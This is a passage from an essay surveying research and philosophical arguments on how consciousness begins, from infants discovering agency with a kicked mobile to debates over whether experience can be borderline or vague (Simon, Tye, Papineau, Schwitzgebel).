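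Pauses mattered as well as kicks. In the first minute, infants often kicked, froze when the mobile moved, and began again once it had stopped. While they controlled the mobile, a typical bout of movement lasted 3.2 seconds and a typical pause 2.3 seconds. A baby who kicked without stopping couldn't tell whether its own foot or something else was moving the mobile, but by keeping still it could see whether the mobile stopped too. The pauses therefore help separate what von Holst and Mittelstaedt called reafference, sensory input caused by one's own movement, from exafference, input caused by something else. Infant 104 was also relatively quiet for about 25 seconds shortly before his burst.

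### How sudden was the discovery?

The evidence for a sudden transition is weaker than the evidence that babies respond to having control. Even if an infant's activity varies at random, activity in the peak minute will exceed the average, and a search for the sharpest rise will always find one. The figures also seem to imply that the infants moved about 9 metres per minute before the mobile moved, so on average they ended only slightly more active than they began.

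Physical systems often fluctuate more and recover more slowly as they approach a sudden transition. In 2016, Kelso proposed looking for these signs. Some infants did fluctuate more before the critical moment, but others fluctuated less, and in infant 104 the fluctuations shrank as that moment approached. Sloan and colleagues interpret this decrease as growing certainty. That may be right, but if both patterns count as signs of a transition, neither is strong evidence for one.

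In Kelso's own model, the infants could have kept kicking for a while after the ribbons came off without expecting anything, because δ takes time to die away. Their frustration suggests that this is not the full explanation. A later study, *Artificial intelligence detects awareness of functional relation with the environment*, applied machine learning to movements in the same task. Such methods may identify when the relation between foot and mobile changes, but researchers can treat that change as a sign of awareness only if they already know that awareness causes it.

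### Discovering agency is not the same as starting to feel

Florida Atlantic University's *Eureka! Groundbreaking Study Uncovers Origin of 'Conscious Awareness'* presented the mobile study as if it had found where consciousness begins. The study is about agency, the ability to act towards an end, and perhaps about the experience of being an agent. An infant could see and hear the mobile and feel the tug on its foot before discovering that it controlled the mobile. Kelso's explanation seems to require this, since he says the baby realises it is in control by perceiving the effects of its kicks.

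Participants in the survey made a similar distinction. While 87 per cent thought newborns have sensory experience, only 35 per cent thought they have experiences of agency. Even if the discovery is as sudden as Kelso believes, it may add a new kind of experience to those the infant already has.

Kelso also denies that the transition would be enough for experience in every system. A robot could run his equations and pass the same critical value, but he thinks it would lack agency and first-person experience because it isn't alive. On his view, then, experience also requires life or something that comes with it. A brain-threshold theorist could add that the baby's brain probably changes abruptly at the moment of discovery. Kelso raised that possibility, but the experiment didn't record brain activity.

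When a baby discovers its own agency with the mobile, it may not be for the first time. Kelso thinks the first discovery probably happens before three months, and cites research in which two-day-old babies sucked more often when doing so let them hear their mother's voice instead of another woman's.

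## Whether consciousness can be half present

As a fertilised egg that feels nothing develops into a baby that has experiences, there may be a period when it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that any experience is present. No experiment on infants has shown that such a period exists, and some philosophers think none could, because they believe experience cannot be half present. If they are right, experience began at a definite point in every child and in evolution, however gradually brains and behaviour changed.

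### Even a dim light is on

The philosopher Jonathan Simon argues in *Vagueness and Zombies* (2017) that being conscious is like a light being on. A light can be bright or dim, but even a dim light is on. Simon accepts that experience can be more or less intense, and that there may be no fact about whether a sensation is a pain or a tickle, but he holds that such a sensation is still definitely an experience.

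Trying to imagine the border leads to the same conclusion. Someone who pictures dreamless sleep giving way to a dream pictures nothing, then perhaps a faint sense of warmth. However faint the warmth is, it is already an experience. The blog post *4. The Negative Semantic Argument* gives the example of a patient on a hospital trolley as an anaesthetic takes effect. The patient may be only partly awake, but being partly awake definitely feels like something.

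The philosopher Michael Antony developed this intuition into an argument, which Schwitzgebel summarises. To understand a vague word such as "bald", a person must be able to picture a series of people with less and less hair, some of them borderline cases. Antony thinks consciousness has no equivalent of hair. Having a point of view can't be the equivalent, because anything with a point of view is already conscious. The number of connected neurons can't be either, because dualists and materialists share the concept of consciousness but disagree about whether neurons are enough for consciousness.

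Simon's own argument starts from the premise that every borderline case has a description that shows any competent speaker why it is borderline. For example, if Al is 5 feet 10 inches tall, his height shows why he is a borderline case of "tall" in a room of average-sized men. Simon then considers "zombies", imaginary creatures that are physically identical to conscious ones but have no experience. If zombies are conceivable, even a complete physical description of a fish leaves open the possibility that the fish definitely feels nothing, so the description can't show that the fish is a borderline case. A description of drifting off to sleep can't show a borderline case either, because experience could stop at an exact moment without the sleeper noticing. Simon concludes that there are no borderline cases of consciousness.

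This argument proves less than it seems to. If zombies are conceivable, even a physical description of a wide-awake adult doesn't show that the adult is conscious, though the adult definitely is. So physical descriptions would fail to reveal borderline cases even if they existed. Simon also makes an exception for the theory that matter has a hidden inner nature that explains consciousness. If that theory is true, he says, people may one day have the concepts to recognise borderline cases.

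### Points of view and dimensions

In 2016, Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen offered a different argument that consciousness is either present or absent. They held that to be conscious is to have a subjective point of view, and compared this to membership of the United Nations, which a country either has or lacks. Monash University's *Changing our understanding of consciousness* quotes Hohwy as saying, "You're always either conscious or not conscious". In his view, people vary in how much they are conscious of and what they do with it.

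The comparison illustrates the view but doesn't support it. United Nations membership is all-or-nothing because the General Assembly votes on it. Statehood itself is less clear-cut, since a region can gain control of its own affairs gradually. A growing brain has no equivalent of the vote, unless some biological change is abrupt enough to serve as one.

Peter Fazekas and Morten Overgaard replied that consciousness does come in degrees, along several dimensions. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen answered in *Response to Fazekas and Overgaard* (2016). The two sides disagreed partly about whether a person's awareness of what they perceive can itself come in degrees.

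Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, applied the idea of dimensions to other species. They proposed five:

| Dimension | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | How much detail the animal experiences through each sense | Elephants probably experience smells in more detail than people do, and sights in less |
| Evaluative richness | How finely it feels things as good or bad | Rats put up with a colder chamber to reach a sweeter drink |
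| Unity | How far its experiences at one moment belong to a single perspective | Most pigeons can transfer learning from one eye to the other for only part of what they see |
| Integration over time | How far its experience forms a continuous stream, with memories and plans | California scrub-jays plan ahead when they store food |
| Selfhood | How far it is aware of itself as distinct from the world | Magpies reportedly notice a mark on their own body in a mirror |

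A species can be high on one dimension of consciousness and low on another, so Birch and his co-authors think it barely makes sense to ask whether a human is more conscious than an octopus. This supports Godfrey-Smith's case against a single scale, but it doesn't show that experience can be half present.

*What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* (2024) uses shapes to explain the difficulty. A shape can vary in several dimensions and still have a property that doesn't come in degrees, such as having four sides. Similarly, animals' experiences could differ in all five ways even if each animal either definitely had experience or definitely lacked it. *Modelling developments in consciousness within a multidimensional framework* describes the dimensions as ways consciousness varies "for conscious entities". *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* uses them to describe what experience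 might be like for crows and their relatives, without trying to prove that these birds have any.

The dimension of unity does create a problem for the comparison with the United Nations. Birds have no structure like the thick bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of a human brain. Birch and his co-authors ask whether a bird might therefore have two conscious perspectives, and an octopus, with its partly independent arms, as many as nine. There may be no fact about how many points of view such an animal has, whereas the members of the United Nations are easy to count. Even so, it could be definite that the animal has at least one point of view.

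Even a scale that measured consciousness itself could have a sharp starting point. The 2024 review notes that the philosopher Andrew Lee favours a "minimal threshold", meaning that any amount of consciousness above zero is enough to be conscious. In the abstract of a talk, *Degrees of Consciousness*, Lee argues that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is correct.

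### Three claims that can't all be true

The dispute matters for theories of the brain because the following claims are each plausible but can't all be true:

- Consciousness is a physical property, such as a pattern of brain activity or a way of processing information.
- Any physical property complex enough to be consciousness is vague.
- Consciousness is sharp.

Complex physical properties seem vague. Suppose, for example, that consciousness is a brain rhythm of roughly 40 cycles a second, as Francis Crick and Christof Koch once suggested. There is no exact frequency at which a rhythm stops being roughly 40. Other theories have the same problem. If consciousness requires an animal to learn across a gap in time, the gap could be half a second or five seconds, and the learning could involve one sense or several.

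Someone who denies that consciousness is physical can easily hold that it is either present or absent, with nothing in between. But the brain still seems to determine when people are conscious, and brains mostly change smoothly. There would then have to be a law of nature that switched experience on at one exact brain state, even though nothing about the brain made that state special.

A materialist could instead deny that the relevant physical property is vague. Mendelovici and Bourget, in *Michael Tye, Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, illustrate this by replacing "roughly 40" with a range from 39.12409825 to 40.185282624 cycles a second. They point out that materialism implies only that consciousness and its physical basis are either both vague or both sharp, so it doesn't imply that consciousness is vague.

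The drawback of this move is that a tiny physical difference makes an enormous difference to experience. A rhythm of 39.12409826 cycles a second falls inside the range, and one of 39.12409824 falls outside it. The two rhythms would take about nineteen months to drift apart by a single cycle, yet only one of the two brains would be conscious. Mendelovici and Bourget say that a materialist could dismiss the apparent size of the difference as an illusion, but they regard having to do so as a significant further drawback.

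Integrated information theory draws a less arbitrary line, at zero, but at the cost of attributing a trace of experience to very simple circuits.

### Tye's panpsychism

The philosopher Michael Tye once thought that consciousness could have borderline cases, as Schwitzgebel recalls in the blog post *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021). In *Vagueness and the evolution of consciousness* (2021), Tye changed his mind and tried to keep what is attractive in all three claims. He proposed that a basic form of consciousness has always existed, while the varied conscious states of animals appeared gradually.

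Tye calls the basic form consciousness*, with an asterisk. It belongs to the smallest constituents of matter and has no content, so being an electron feels like something, but not like anything in particular. A rock contains many such particles but isn't conscious as a whole. In an animal, consciousness* transfers from the particles to a brain state when that state represents something and is "poised" to guide action and thought. A state that represents red then feels like seeing red. He compares this to a play, whose elegant acts can make the whole elegant only if they fit together in the right way.

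Tye holds that consciousness* is sharp, while the detailed consciousness animals have can be vague. He argues that people think of all consciousness as sharp because they confuse the two.

In his review of Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher David Papineau objected that Tye's theory faces the same problem as the theories it is meant to replace. Tye admits that a simple animal can have a state that is only partly poised to guide its behaviour. If consciousness* transfers to the state at some exact degree of being poised, that degree is as arbitrary as a cut-off in brain rhythms. If there is no exact degree, it is vague whether the animal's state has consciousness*.

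Mendelovici and Bourget make much the same objection. Tye answers that a sharp property can play a vague role, as a person with an exact height might be a borderline case of a leader. Mendelovici and Bourget accept this but point out that it doesn't explain when the transfer takes place. As stated, the objection seems decisive to me only against the claim that Tye's theory makes animal experience sharp.

 

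Electrons may be definitely conscious* on this theory, but that doesn't help anyone decide when the first animal was.

Papineau would rather give up the claim that consciousness is sharp, which removes the conflict between the other two claims. He must then accept borderline experiences that nobody can imagine. He suspects that people are convinced consciousness is sharp because of a lingering dualism, much as belief in a vital force once made life seem all-or-nothing. Tye rejects the comparison because a similar change in ideas about consciousness would imply that experience had never existed. Papineau replies that people could be right that experience exists but wrong to think of it as something extra and non-physical.

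### Schwitzgebel's four options

Schwitzgebel reaches a similar conclusion by asking which things are conscious. He thinks there are only four possible kinds of answer:

- Nothing is conscious (eliminativism).
- Everything is conscious (panpsychism).
- Some things are conscious and others aren't, with a sharp line between them (saltation).
- Some things are conscious and others aren't, with borderline cases between them (indeterminacy).

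Saying that everything is conscious, or that nothing is, doesn't easily avoid the problem. A panpsychist who thinks that every electron is conscious still has to say which combinations of particles are conscious. If all of them are, each particle in a person's body belongs to a vast number of conscious systems. If only some are, the line between conscious and non-conscious combinations is either sharp or vague. An eliminativist may reject the philosophical concept of consciousness but will probably want a replacement that applies to people in pain and not to stones, which raises the same question of whether the line is sharp or vague.

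Most people who study the brain therefore have to choose between saltation and indeterminacy. Schwitzgebel argues against two versions of saltation, which differ in how much experience appears at the point where consciousness begins.

### A sudden leap

On what Schwitzgebel calls the Perfectly Sharp Phase Transition View, a great deal changes at once, as when a wooden beam bends a little more with each added kilogram and then snaps. The beam cracks loudly, the load falls, and one end can now move without the other. Schwitzgebel argues that if consciousness began like this, many other things should change with it, such as memory, attention and the way an animal plans its actions.

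Waking up isn't a sudden start of consciousness, because dreamers are already conscious. Recovery from anaesthesia and the almost continuous variation in animals' abilities don't reveal a sudden start either. There is also no known moment in a fetus's development when everything changes, and even birth takes time.

Someone who thinks consciousness begins suddenly could reply that only consciousness changes sharply, while everything else in the brain changes gradually. Schwitzgebel objects that this separates consciousness from the brain processes that are supposed to explain it and from the behaviour that counts as evidence for it. It would also make consciousness almost useless, because an animal that suddenly gained a rich inner life would go on remembering, deciding and acting much as before.

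This argument is strong against the claim that there can never be a borderline case, but much weaker against the claim that consciousness usually begins quickly. A beam snaps quickly but still passes through intermediate states, as freezing water does. If ignition produces experience, the brain might also pass through intermediate states during the few hundredths of a second in which activity spreads through the workspace.

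### A luminous penny

The other version of saltation avoids a dramatic change by making the first experience tiny. Schwitzgebel calls this the Luminous Penny View, after his comparison of experience with money. He asks readers to imagine their visual field shrinking to a small grey dot, which then goes out. Experiencing the dot would be only slightly different from experiencing nothing, but still definitely different.

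Animals with only a tiny amount of experience are hard to find. A lizard can see a good deal, so if it has visual experience at all, one would expect more than a grey dot. The same goes for ants and snails, which also have fairly complex senses. The search for a simple enough system leads towards something like a thermostat, which registers only "too cold" or "okay". David Chalmers reasoned similarly in the 1990s and reached a conclusion close to panpsychism.

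This argument assumes that an animal's experience roughly matches what it can sense. A latecomer theorist would deny that, because the lizard's vision might be entirely unconscious, as blindsight seems to be, and its first experience might be a faint hunger. Schwitzgebel finds it odd that a lizard could be conscious without being visually conscious. This is a weak objection coming from him, because he also thinks any true theory of consciousness must be radically contrary to common sense.

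This reply does not answer his more general argument. Anyone who gives this reply still has to explain why the faint hunger began with one particular connection between neurons and not with the one before it. If there was no reason, the first experience is tiny but its starting point is just as arbitrary as before.

### Does the answer to inconceivability beg the question?

Schwitzgebel agrees that nobody can imagine what a borderline experience would be like. He thinks the demand to imagine it is incoherent, because it wouldn't be like anything definite. Someone who looked at a crowd through a filter that showed only definitely bald people would never see a borderline case of baldness, but would be wrong to conclude that none exist. Likewise, imagining an experience from the inside produces either a definite experience or nothing.

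He also compares borderline experience with imaginary numbers. Nobody can count 3*i* sheep, where *i* is the square root of −1, but the number isn't contradictory, and physicists use such numbers in quantum mechanics.

Schwitzgebel uses his explanation of why nobody can imagine a borderline case of consciousness only to show that people should expect this failure whether or not such cases are possible. The explanation may seem to assume that borderline cases exist, and it would be circular if he offered it as evidence for them, but he does not.

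Suppose someone thinks consciousness is equally likely to be sharp or vague, and tries to imagine a borderline case. If consciousness is sharp, they are certain to fail. If it is vague and Schwitzgebel is right about imagination, they are also certain to fail, so failing leaves each probability at 50 per cent. Even if vagueness would give them a one-in-five chance of success, failing would raise the probability of sharpness only to 1 / (1 + 0.8), or about 56 per cent.

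Papineau, following Nagel, also distinguishes different ways of imagining a mental state. Imagining it from the inside means putting oneself into a similar state. If the state is only borderline conscious, the attempt to copy it may be borderline too. Imagining it from the outside is easier, because a person can picture a brain in which information is only partly available for guiding action. On some theories, this is a borderline case of consciousness.

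Someone who thinks consciousness has a sharp boundary can still object that it differs from baldness. There may be nothing more to an experience than how it feels from the inside, in which case a state that doesn't definitely feel like anything would be a state without feeling. Schwitzgebel has to distinguish such a state from one that definitely feels like nothing, and his opponents deny that there is a difference. Neither side can settle this by appealing to imagination without assuming what it wants to prove.

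Schwitzgebel's positive case rests on the physical basis of consciousness and on the problems with the other options. He assumes that some ordinary physical or functional account of consciousness is correct, and he acknowledges that someone certain that consciousness has a sharp boundary could instead use the argument to reject all such accounts. For a materialist, though, it seems more reasonable to doubt an intuition about unfamiliar states than to accept an unexplained sharp boundary in a brain that changes smoothly.

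### What borderline cases would mean for how consciousness began

If borderline experience is possible, the natural places to look for it are evolution, development, and the transitions into and out of sleep. Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, suggests octopuses, fish and late-stage fetuses as possible cases. Schwitzgebel doesn't commit to any particular case, but he lists some possibilities in people who are otherwise definitely conscious. For instance, most people see a picture shown for 200 milliseconds before a mask covers it, but miss one shown for 30 milliseconds. At some duration in between, it may be indeterminate whether they experience the picture.

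*Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* argues that an artificial system could make information available to only some of its processes. This partial ignition might be neither definitely conscious nor definitely not conscious.

Papineau describes another kind of indeterminacy, which fits gradualism less well. He imagines a community with a word for whale oil that starts using a petroleum product that looks the same and serves the same purposes. There may be no answer to whether the old word applies to the new product, even though the two substances are distinct. It might likewise be indeterminate whether "conscious" refers to a particular kind of brain tissue or to the job that tissue does. In that case, there might be no fact about whether an octopus is conscious, even if each of these properties had appeared suddenly. Schwitzgebel's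 argument concerns cases partway along a continuum, and a gradual beginning needs this kind of indeterminacy.

Borderline cases of that kind would answer the objection that gradual assembly must end in a decisive last step. James's balance tips when the final ounce is added, but losing one particular hair doesn't make anyone bald. If consciousness is like baldness in this respect, its components could have accumulated without there being a first conscious animal.

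This would make a gradual beginning possible, but it wouldn't show how long that beginning took. The period of indeterminacy could have lasted millions of years during evolution, or it could last a fraction of a second each time a brain wakes up. Only evidence about how quickly the relevant property developed could distinguish these possibilities, and to find that evidence we would need to know which property is relevant.

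Vagueness also would not show that acting in the world produced experience. Schwitzgebel applies the same reasoning to Merker's stable model of the world, open-ended learning and the global workspace. An animal can be better or worse at allowing for its own movements, and a brain can share information more or less widely. An action-based theorist and a brain-based theorist could therefore agree that there was no first conscious animal and still disagree about what made later animals conscious.
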